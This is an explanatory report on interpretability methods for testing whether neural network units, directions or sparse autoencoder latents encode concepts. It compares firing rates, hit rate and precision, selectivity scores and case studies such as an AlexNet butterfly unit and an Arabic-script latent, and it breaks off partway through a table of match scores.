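# Testing whether a neural network unit or direction encodes a concept: firing rates, cosine similarity and overlap measures

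## What it means for a unit or direction to encode a concept

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. Many of their findings are claims that a particular part of the network encodes a particular concept, which may be as concrete as coffee or as broad as formal English.

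Researchers use the word "encodes" loosely. It can mean only that a neuron tends to be more active when the concept is present. It can also mean that the network uses that neuron whenever it processes the concept, which is much harder to show.

### Activations, units and directions

For each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, every layer of a language model produces an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, one per neuron. Getting a single vector for the whole text requires a rule for combining the token vectors, such as taking each neuron's largest value or its average. The choice matters because a single mention of coffee in a long text may give a neuron a high largest value but barely change its average.

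A unit is any part of the network that gives one number per input. The simplest unit is a single neuron. A direction also defines a unit. It is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation vector. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives one number, the projection. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) write the activation vector for input x as f(x) and its projection onto a direction u as f(x)·u. If three neurons take the values (2, 0, 1) and u is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0. A single neuron is the special case in which u has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

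One way to find a direction for a concept is to average a network's activations over many inputs that involve the concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a three-neuron network whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many contexts that involve cats. That average is a candidate "cat direction". Researchers often subtract the average over inputs without cats to remove whatever all inputs share.

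A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without any labels. It is a small added network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is the activation of a latent, the SAE's own kind of unit, and is never negative. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the latent activations, and the second penalty pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.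 The latents do not describe the rest, so the layer could still contain information about coffee even if the SAE had no coffee latent.

### Why one neuron may respond to several concepts

Early interpretability researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept, like the hypothetical "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, which responds only to one's grandmother. Instead, they often found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

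In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 fire together for cat, neurons 1 and 3 for chair, and neurons 2 and 3 for bread. Every neuron is polysemantic, but the three concepts are still perfectly distinguishable. With activations of 0 or 1, cat is (1, 1, 0), chair is (1, 0, 1) and bread is (0, 1, 1). The dot product with the direction (½, ½, −½) is 1 for cat and 0 for chair and bread.

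Superposition is a different idea, though writers often confuse the two. It is the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap somewhat. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, so a code that assigns a pair to each concept could in principle represent thousands of concepts. The drawback is interference between concepts. Suppose the network detects "cat" by adding up neurons 1 and 2. A cat input gives 2 and a chair input gives 1, because chair also uses neuron 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. But an input with both a chair and bread gives (1, 1, 2), so neurons 1 and 2 again add up to 2 and the network wrongly detects a cat. In the three-neuron case, the direction with the minus sign avoids this error. When there are more concepts than neurons, no set of directions can avoid it for every concept, and the scheme works only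 if few concepts occur at once.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition have used idealised settings in which concepts are rare and uncorrelated, whereas real concepts, such as coffee and breakfast, often occur together. A polysemantic neuron is also not by itself evidence of superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways polysemanticity can arise. In the simplest, concepts have separate, perpendicular directions that happen not to line up with the neurons.

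Researchers now dispute how common polysemantic neurons are. The textbook example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped make that example famous and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the essay's estimate that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected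 that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

Nanda's objection has force because the count depends heavily on the standard. OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, meaning that they accounted for most of what activated the neuron most strongly. Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The two figures rest on different tests, and it is easier to find a theme in the inputs that most activate a neuron than to predict its firing from a written explanation. Any test of a unit also tests the label the researcher chose. In the V-shape case, the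 neuron looks unselective when scored against "cat" but may look selective when scored against "V-shaped contour".

### The table behind the measures

Nearly all the common measures start from the same table, with one row per input and one column per unit. A tiny invented version, with a column of human labels added, looks like this:

| Text | About coffee? | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
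| She ordered a flat white. | yes | 3.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| The espresso machine broke. | yes | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Green tea steeps for two minutes. | no | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| The court adjourned until Monday. | no | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |

A unit fires on an input when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, unit A fires on the first three texts.

Firing rates and label-match scores are calculated from one column of the activation table, which shows the texts on which unit A fires. A label-match score measures how well those texts agree with the ones that people labelled as being about coffee. The other measures use rows. An active count is the number of units that fire on one text. To compare two concepts, a researcher can average the coffee rows into one mean activation vector and the tea rows into another, then calculate their cosine similarity, which measures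 how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Alternatively, the researcher can list the units active for coffee and the units active for tea and count how many appear on both lists.

In a table of activations with one row per text and one column per unit, "overlap" and "cosine" can each refer to two different tests. An overlap may compare the texts on which unit A fires with the texts about coffee, or the units active for coffee with the units active for tea. A cosine may compare unit A's column with a column of labels, written as ones and zeros, or it may compare two averaged rows. The two tests can disagree, since coffee and tea could activate almost the same units, giving a high overlap between the two sets of units, while one remaining unit separates them without error.

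### Four requirements

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with brains and have worked out more carefully what such claims involve. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues distinguish four relations that bear on whether a neural response represents a feature of the world. The response may be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processing uses the response. An earlier version, *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), called these relations desiderata. The published paper calls them dimensions and does not require every claim to meet all four, though it adds that strong evidence comes only from a combination of studies. Someone who says without qualification that a unit encodes a concept is asserting all four, so in that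 sense they are requirements.

Pohl and colleagues use information theory to state the first three. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Mutual information, written I(s;r), is the number of bits by which knowing the response r reduces uncertainty about the feature s.

- **Sensitivity** is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Neurons in the brain's middle temporal area are sensitive to motion, because their activity allows a researcher to predict which way an object is moving.
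- **Specificity** is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's own variation that the feature explains. The fusiform face area, a region of the visual brain, responds to faces and not to houses, which suggests specificity to faces.
- **Invariance** to another feature n is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). It equals 1 when n explains nothing about the response beyond what s already explains. Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond to an object's category regardless of which way the object is turned.
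- **Functionality** has no such formula, because use is a matter of cause and effect. When experimenters stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, the animals' reports of motion shifted towards the direction that those neurons prefer.

A unit can score differently on sensitivity, specificity and invariance, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a set of texts are about coffee and, independently, half are in French. A unit has four equally common levels, with 0 and 1 occurring on other topics and 2 and 3 on coffee. The topic has 1 bit of entropy, the unit has 2, and they share 1. Sensitivity is therefore 1/1 = 1, since the level always reveals the topic. Specificity is only 1/2, because half of the unit's variation has another source. If that source is random noise, the unit is fully invariant to language. If French texts always produce the higher level of each pair, invariance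 to language is 0, but sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

These scores also depend on which features the researcher includes. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for a neural response to ripeness that uses only apples that turn red as they ripen. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. Adding apples that stay green when ripe would expose the mistake.

The terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" do not have consistent meanings across fields and papers. In medical and statistical testing, sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly rejects. Pohl and colleagues warn that their quantities are mathematically different from these. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when a latent is active, which is closer to what statisticians call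 precision.

### Whether decodable information is enough

People disagree about whether a network must use information about a concept to encode it, or whether carrying the information is enough. To test whether a layer carries the information, a researcher can train a decoder, a separate model that infers the concept from activation vectors. If the decoder beats chance on new inputs, the layer carries information about the concept. The disagreement over whether this counts as encoding is partly about words, but both sides have substantive arguments.

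Decodable information is often all that a practical task requires. Someone who wants an alarm to sound when a conversation turns to explosives needs a reliable signal, whether or not the model itself uses it. Decoding accuracy also has a clear scale, from chance to perfect. Use is less clear-cut, since it can vary with the task. Pohl and colleagues discuss evidence that parts of the brain may specifically represent the number of items in view only when number matters to the task. If encoding strictly required use, we might have to say that a unit encodes coffee during one task but not the next, even if its activity has not changed.

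The opposing argument is that decodability is too easy to achieve. The raw text already contains everything needed to tell whether it is about coffee, and processing can preserve or lose that information but cannot add to it. A sufficiently flexible decoder will therefore detect the topic almost anywhere in the early layers. Similarly, sophisticated models can decode object categories from early visual areas of the brain, long before the stage at which neurons respond specifically to categories. Decodable information can also be a by-product. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that receives spillover from its neighbour. Its activity would predict both the ripeness of an apple and the decision to eat it, but would play no part in that decision. They conclude that a representation should carry information that the brain also uses.

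Many researchers allow only simple decoders, usually linear ones, because a single later neuron could perform the same calculation. This rules out the most far-fetched findings, but it shows only that the network could easily read the information, not that it does. Templeton and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the concept should be present when the latent is active and intervening on the latent should change the model's behaviour accordingly. That seems the better standard for the word "encodes". Where the only evidence is a decoder, "carries information about" is accurate.

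### A unit, a direction, a layer

We need different evidence to show that a unit encodes the concept of coffee, that a direction does, and that the layer as a whole does, although the three claims sound alike.

In the toy network with cats, chairs and bread, no single neuron is specific to cat, but a direction is. Similarly, Pohl and colleagues report that individual neurons in the primary visual cortex are not invariant to an image's contrast, yet researchers can decode a line's orientation from the whole population at any contrast. Someone who tested the neurons only one at a time would wrongly conclude that orientation cannot be decoded independently of contrast.

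Klindt and colleagues took a layer of 256 neurons from an artificial image network and used a clustering method to find 256 directions in its activations. They scored each neuron and direction by how similar its five most activating images were, and the directions scored higher. The test is limited because it covers only the extreme top of each unit's range, and the automatic similarity measure matched human judgements well only in the network's early layers. Directions also don't always have the advantage. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that certain neurons in language models give as sparse a description as SAE latents.

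A layer can also carry a concept that no single direction captures with a threshold. Suppose a text is about coffee exactly when one of two neurons is active and the other is not. The coffee cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the others are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If all four are equally common, each neuron is active on half of the coffee texts and half of the rest, so neither neuron alone helps predict whether a text is about coffee. For any direction (a, b), the coffee cases project to a and b, and the others to 0 and a + b. Both pairs have the same average, so no cut-off can separate them. A decoder that checks whether the two neurons differ is right every time. A single direction may also be a poor fit for a concept with many values. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes geometric structure inside networks that mirrors structure in the world, such as a wheel of colours and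 a cycle of months.

Failing to find a single neuron that encodes coffee does not settle whether the layer encodes it. Even if a decoder can detect coffee from the whole layer's activations, this does not show that any one neuron encodes it.

### The coffee example

We can compare the measures on one invented data set of 10,000 texts, 100 of which are about coffee. Unit A has one activation for each text, and it fires when that activation exceeds a fixed threshold.

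| | Unit A fires | Unit A does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About coffee | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not about coffee | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Unit A fires on nearly all the coffee texts and a very small share of the others, but because coffee texts are rare, most of the texts it fires on are not about coffee. The table doesn't show what those 198 texts are about. If they are about tea, cafés and breakfast, the label "coffee unit" may be too narrow, as "cat" perhaps was for the V-shape neuron. If they are unrelated, such as tax forms and football reports, unit A has several meanings or is noisy. Even a perfect match between firing and label would not show whether later parts of the network use unit A.

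## How often a unit fires with and without the concept

The table of 10,000 texts yields four percentages that could each describe how often unit A fires, and they range from 2% to 90%.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Unit A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | share of all texts on which the unit fires | 288 / 10,000 | 2.88% |
| Hit rate | share of coffee texts on which the unit fires | 90 / 100 | 90% |
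| False-alarm rate | share of other texts on which the unit fires | 198 / 9,900 | 2% |
| Precision | share of the unit's firings that fall on coffee texts | 90 / 288 | 31% |

The evidence that unit A has something to do with coffee is the difference between its 90% hit rate and its 2% false-alarm rate. The firing rate alone gives no information about coffee. A unit that fired at random on 2.88% of texts would have the same firing rate as unit A, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be about 2.88%, and its precision would be about 1%, the share of coffee texts in the data. A high hit rate alone isn't enough either, because a unit that fires on every text has a hit rate of 100%. Many papers call the hit rate "recall" or "sensitivity".

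### Why a rare concept lowers precision

Unit A looks like a good detector if we go by its hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a poor one if we go by its precision. The reason is that coffee texts are rare. Bayes' rule gives the precision in terms of the hit rate h, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p, which is the share of all inputs that contain the concept:

precision = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

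For unit A, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) = 0.009 / 0.0288, or about 31%. The denominator is the unit's overall firing rate. Unit A fires on only 2% of the texts that are not about coffee, but there are 99 times as many of them as texts about coffee, so most of its firings are on texts that are not about coffee.

The same unit would have a precision of 98% if half of the texts were about coffee, 83% if one in ten were, and 4% if one in a thousand were. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would stay the same, as long as the mix of texts within each group did not change. Researchers often test a unit on equal numbers of texts with and without the concept. A unit with a precision of 98% on such a set can have a precision of 31% on ordinary text.

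The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the factor by which a firing multiplies the odds that the concept is present. For unit A it is 90/2 = 45, so a firing raises the odds that a text is about coffee from 1:99 to 45:99. To reach 90% precision while still firing on 90 coffee texts, unit A could fire on at most 10 of the 9,900 other texts, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

### How the threshold moves every figure

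All four percentages depend on the firing threshold. Here are invented counts for unit A at four thresholds, including the original one.

| Threshold | Coffee texts | Other texts | Firing rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 1,485 | 15.83% | 98% | 15% | 6% |
| Original | 90 | 198 | 2.88% | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| High | 60 | 15 | 0.75% | 60% | 0.15% | 80% |
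| Very high | 20 | 1 | 0.21% | 20% | 0.01% | 95% |

Raising the threshold never increases the firing rate, hit rate or false-alarm rate. It usually increases precision, but precision can fall if the unit's strongest activations are responses to something else, such as tea. Someone promoting unit A could truthfully quote a hit rate of 98% or a precision of 95%, but no single threshold gives both. A claim about a unit therefore needs to include the hit rate and precision at the same stated threshold, ideally one chosen on different texts from those used for scoring.

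Zero is a natural threshold for SAE latents, which are exactly zero on most inputs. Projections onto a direction and neurons that can take negative values have no such obvious threshold.

### Scores based on averages

Comparing average activations avoids the need for a threshold. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units in image classifiers this way. They averaged each unit's activation over every class of images, took the class with the highest average, μ_max, and compared it with the average over all the other classes, μ_other:

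selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Later papers call this class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS. If activations are never negative, the score runs from 0, when the unit's average activation is the same for every class, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. Morcos and colleagues warned that it is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their analyses with mutual information and found similar results.

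Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (average with the concept − average without it) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as a large effect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses d to rank SAE latents by how differently they respond to reasoning text and other text.

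CCMAS and Cohen's d can both be high for a unit that doesn't fire on most examples of the concept. Suppose that, on the same 10,000 texts, an invented unit E has an activation of 10 on 10 of the coffee texts and 0 on the other 90. It also has an activation of 1 on 99 of the 9,900 other texts and 0 on the rest. Its average is 1 on coffee texts and 0.01 elsewhere, so its CCMAS is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98. Its Cohen's d is about 3.1, nearly four times the usual cut-off for a large effect. Yet with a threshold of zero, its hit rate is only 10% and its precision is 10/109, or 9%. Its average on coffee texts is the same as that of a unit with an activation of 1 on all 100 of them.

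Cohen's d also depends on the sizes of the two groups, because the pooled standard deviation gives more weight to the larger one. Here the larger group is the 9,900 texts on which unit E barely varies. With 100 coffee texts and only 100 others, and the same group averages, the spread among the coffee texts counts for much more, and d falls from 3.1 to about 0.46 even though the unit is the same.

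The choice of score also affects how many selective units a researcher finds. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) tested for face-selective units in a version of the image network VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. Lado and Dobs chose this network because parts of it specialise in faces, and disabling those parts selectively harms its face recognition. An index that requires roughly twice as strong a response to faces classified up to 20% of units in a layer as selective. Two significance tests and d-prime, another standardised difference, classified at most 3% as selective. Part of this gap arises because some cut-offs are stricter than others. But the rankings also differed, and when Lado and Dobs scored whole filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image) instead of single units, d-prime classified the most as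 selective, up to 35%.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

The most thorough comparison of these scores on one network is now several years old, but its main example is still instructive. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the activations of 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers and scored each unit in several ways:

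- Precision was the largest share of the unit's 60 most activating images that came from a single category. An earlier team had called any unit above 0.75 an "object detector".
- CCMAS compared the average activation for the unit's best category with the average for all other images.
- Recall at perfect precision was the share of a category's images that activated the unit more than any image from outside the category. A looser version allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other categories.
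- Maximum informedness was the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any threshold and category could give.

Many units looked highly selective by precision or CCMAS. In the last hidden layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9 and 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9. But the highest recall at perfect precision for any unit in the study was only 0.08. That unit responded most strongly to Monarch butterflies, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

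Unit fc6.1199 shows the conflict most clearly. Its precision was 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 images were Monarch butterflies, and its CCMAS was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the data, and 72 Monarch images did not activate the unit at all. With the threshold that maximised informedness, at 0.82, more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarch butterflies.

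Gale and colleagues call this last figure a false-alarm rate, but their own methods section defines that rate as the share of images outside the category that exceed the threshold, as this report does. The 99% is instead the share of the unit's firings that come from images outside the category, or one minus precision. The false-alarm rate is at most 18%, because informedness (0.82 here) is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate cannot exceed 100%.

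Much of the 99% is a base-rate effect, because monarch butterflies make up only 0.17% of the images. If a unit fired on 90% of them and 8% of everything else, its informedness would be 0.82, but about 98% of its firings would still be on other images. If it fired on only 1% of everything else, 87% of its firings would still be on other images. Informedness also doesn't depend on how rare the category is, so the threshold that maximises it tends to be low and let in many other images.

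The hit rate of 59 out of 1,241 is low because the threshold admits only 60 images, so even a perfect butterfly detector would have a hit rate of 4.8% there. The figure shows that precision on the top 60 images gives almost no information about the hit rate. Butterflies occur across fc6.1199's entire range of activations, including zero, which is stronger evidence against calling it a butterfly detector.

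CCMAS has worse problems. The hidden unit with the highest score, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 on its top 100 images. Another unit scored 0.81 for maypoles and almost exactly the same for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common category among its top images. Gale and colleagues attribute this to the many images that don't activate a unit at all, which bring its average for most categories close to zero. They also construct the opposite case, a unit that responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one category. With averages of 0.9 for that category and 0.8 for the rest, its CCMAS would be 0.1/1.7, or 0.06, even if every image in that category activated it more than any other image did.

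### Grandmother cells and object detectors

Disputes about how selective a unit must be predate modern neural networks. The cognitive scientist Jerome Lettvin introduced the phrase "grandmother cell" around 1969, in a comic story about a surgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing the brain cells that respond to her. The phrase came to name the view that a single cell responds only to one person or object, which few neuroscientists wanted to defend. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients found neurons that fired for pictures of one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry. They didn't claim to have found grandmother cells, because they could show each patient only a limited set of pictures and could not rule out that the same neuron would also fire for someone they had not tested.

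Researchers can test every unit in an artificial network on every image, so they can measure the strict version of the idea. A unit is "localist" for a category if every member activates it more than every non-member does, so that some threshold gives a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. Gale and colleagues found no such units in AlexNet's hidden layers. Some of the same researchers had earlier found many in small recurrent networks, which process items one after another, but only when the network had to remember several words at once. Their explanation is that overlapping codes become ambiguous when a network must hold several items together, much as a chair and bread together looked like a cat in the three-neuron example. They acknowledge that the small size of those networks might instead explain the difference.

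Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One could reserve the term for perfect units. A more moderate standard would require some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Unit A meets this standard at the high threshold, with 60 hits, 40 misses and 15 false alarms, but not at its original threshold, where it has 90 hits and 198 false alarms. The result depends on how many texts without the concept are in the data. With ten times as many, unit A would have 150 false alarms at the high threshold and would fail there too.

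The same paper examined units in two newer image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that an overlap-based method (intersection over union, which the next section explains) had labelled as bus detectors. With a threshold of zero, one of the best VGG-16 units fired on 99% of bus images, but also on 64% of the others. Its average activation was about eight times higher for buses, so it clearly had some relation to them. It would be accurate to say that the unit responds more strongly to buses, but calling it a "bus detector" would suggest too much.

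### The Arabic-script latent

Researchers train SAEs partly to find units that are more selective than neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They closely examined a few of an SAE's 4,096 latents, including one that seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. For each of these latents, they tested precision, which they call specificity, and hit rate, which they call sensitivity.

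Arabic script is easy to label automatically because its characters belong to known ranges of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. It made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That second share, the latent's precision, rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5.

For such a rare script, 81% is impressive. By Bayes' rule, the latent's hit rate must be about 3,300 times its false-alarm rate, compared with 45 times for unit A. The latent therefore fires on at most about 0.03% of non-Arabic tokens. This is far better than anything in AlexNet, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Bricken and colleagues picked concepts that simple rules could identify, and a script is much easier to define than an object.

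The latent's hit rate was less impressive. In a set of random examples, it did not fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different latent fired on exactly those five. When the model's vocabulary split an Arabic character into several tokens, the original latent fired only on the last token, and another latent fired on the first. Because several latents together represent Arabic script, measuring only one would underestimate how much of it the SAE captures.

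Bricken and colleagues prioritized precision because they wanted to rule out neurons that respond to unrelated things. The neuron whose activity most resembled the Arabic latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They also argue that strong activations matter most, because a latent's effect on a one-layer model's output is roughly proportional to its activation.

The labels can also be wrong. In one study of a latent for DNA sequences, the automatic rule for recognising DNA missed sequences containing spaces, punctuation or gaps, but the latent fired on them. A calculation based on the rule counts these correct responses as false alarms.

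### Latents that miss similar text

Researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. This gives them some idea of its precision but not of its hit rate, because they never see the texts that don't activate it. To estimate the hit rate, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated a latent, asked a language model to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. They did not give the language model a description of the latent, so a badly worded description could not distort the result.

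They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the generated passages were simply poor imitations, human judges compared passages that had failed to activate a latent with its real examples, without knowing which were which. The judges found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

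The 82 are only 6% of the interpretable latents, but the study probably underestimates the problem. Tian and colleagues could test only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened passages. For SAEs of this size, these rules excluded 79% of latents.

Larger SAEs scored lower on average, with 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, a latent labeled "mathematics" may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra latent fires there instead, and the label gives no sign of this exception.

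### Latents that fire on almost everything or almost nothing

Some latents fire on so many tokens that a high hit rate isn't evidence that they encode a concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports several latents in public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that fire on over 90% of tokens. One was automatically labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", but it fired on 96.67% of tokens. Even if it fired on every mention of the climate, its hit rate would exceed its false-alarm rate by only about 3 percentage points.

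*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that such latents reflect something in the model itself rather than training errors. The study looked at latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. When the researchers removed these latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, far fewer frequent latents appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents had no such effect.

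Many of these latents track properties relevant to nearly every token. Some track position in a sentence or paragraph. Others relate to parts of speech, or to how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most start with R. A test based on topics such as coffee and climate change would miss these properties and make the latents look meaningless.

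Sun and colleagues also found latents whose subject seems to change between texts. One appeared to track facts about a casino in one passage and about healthcare in the next, so a hit rate for "casino" measured on the first passage would not apply to the second.

Frequent latents also matter because they supply a disproportionate share of an SAE's activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of SAEs, each with thousands of latents. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. The latents with the largest shares of activation were also harder to interpret than the rest, so an average over all latents makes an SAE look easier to interpret than it is.

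At the other extreme, a very low firing rate alone is weak evidence that a latent represents something rare and specific. The Arabic latent does, and it can fire on at most about 0.16% of tokens. But *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, about 60% of which fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rarely firing latents detected almost the same direction, so they did not appear to represent thousands of rare concepts. On one input, 95% of them fired together, and the author could not work out what they represented. A commenter suggested that training was gradually switching these latents off and had not finished. If so, their exact firing rates depend on when training stopped.

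Latents that rarely fire are also hard to test. Zhang and Wang imagine one that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. There is a 90% chance that it never fires in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, in which case the sample gives no evidence of either meaning. Researchers have to include inputs that they expect to activate such a latent, but precision on this enriched sample will be higher than on ordinary text.

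### Coffee, coffins and the choice of contrast texts

The false-alarm rate also depends on which concept-free texts a researcher includes. Ronge and colleagues studied a latent labelled "references to coffee" that fired on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". A latent labelled as being about Morocco fired on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, fired after phrases like "cup of", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.

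A random sample would probably miss this. Suppose that 5 of the 9,900 texts in the running example mentioned coffins and unit A fired on all of them. They would contribute only 0.05 percentage points to its false-alarm rate of 2%. If the researcher compared 100 coffee texts with 100 coffin texts instead, the false-alarm rate could be 100%. Both rates would be correct for the texts used, but the random sample shows how the unit behaves on ordinary text, while the coffin texts help to show what it responds to.

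Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and did not try to estimate how common such latents are. They also found a coffee latent that behaved largely as its label suggested. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly to sentences closely related to coffee, although it missed some specialist words such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". Their results are a reason to check each latent against look-alike words before trusting its label, but they do not show that coffee latents in general are spelling detectors.

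### Association and silence

Unit A's hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 2% show that its firing is correlated with coffee in these 10,000 texts, but the cause could be something else that the coffee texts share. If most of them were café reviews, unit A might respond to reviews. Ma and colleagues found many such cases among latents that seemed to represent reasoning. They took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d and, for each one, inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. Words like "wait" are common in written-out reasoning, so a latent that responds to them will separate reasoning from other text very well.

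Silence is even harder to interpret. A unit that stays silent on 100 random coffee texts could still have a hit rate of 3% on coffee texts in general, because a unit with that hit rate would be silent on all 100 about 5% of the time. The threshold may also hide a difference. A unit with an activation of 0.4 on every coffee text and 0.1 on all others never exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, even though its activations separate the two groups perfectly. Another unit may also be active where the first is silent, as with the Arabic prefix "al-".

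A unit can also indicate a concept by not firing. A unit that fires on every text except those about coffee has a hit rate of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A search for units with high hit rates would rank it last, even though its firing distinguishes coffee texts from all others without error.

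## Scoring the match between a unit's firing and a concept's labels

Hit rate and precision can favour different labels, so a researcher finding the best label for each of thousands of units needs a single score for every pairing of a unit and a concept. The common scores all use the same four counts. For unit A and coffee, these are 90 hits, 10 misses (coffee texts on which the unit does not fire), 198 false alarms and 9,702 correct rejections (other texts on which it does not fire).

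| Score | Calculation | Unit A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) / all texts | 0.979 |
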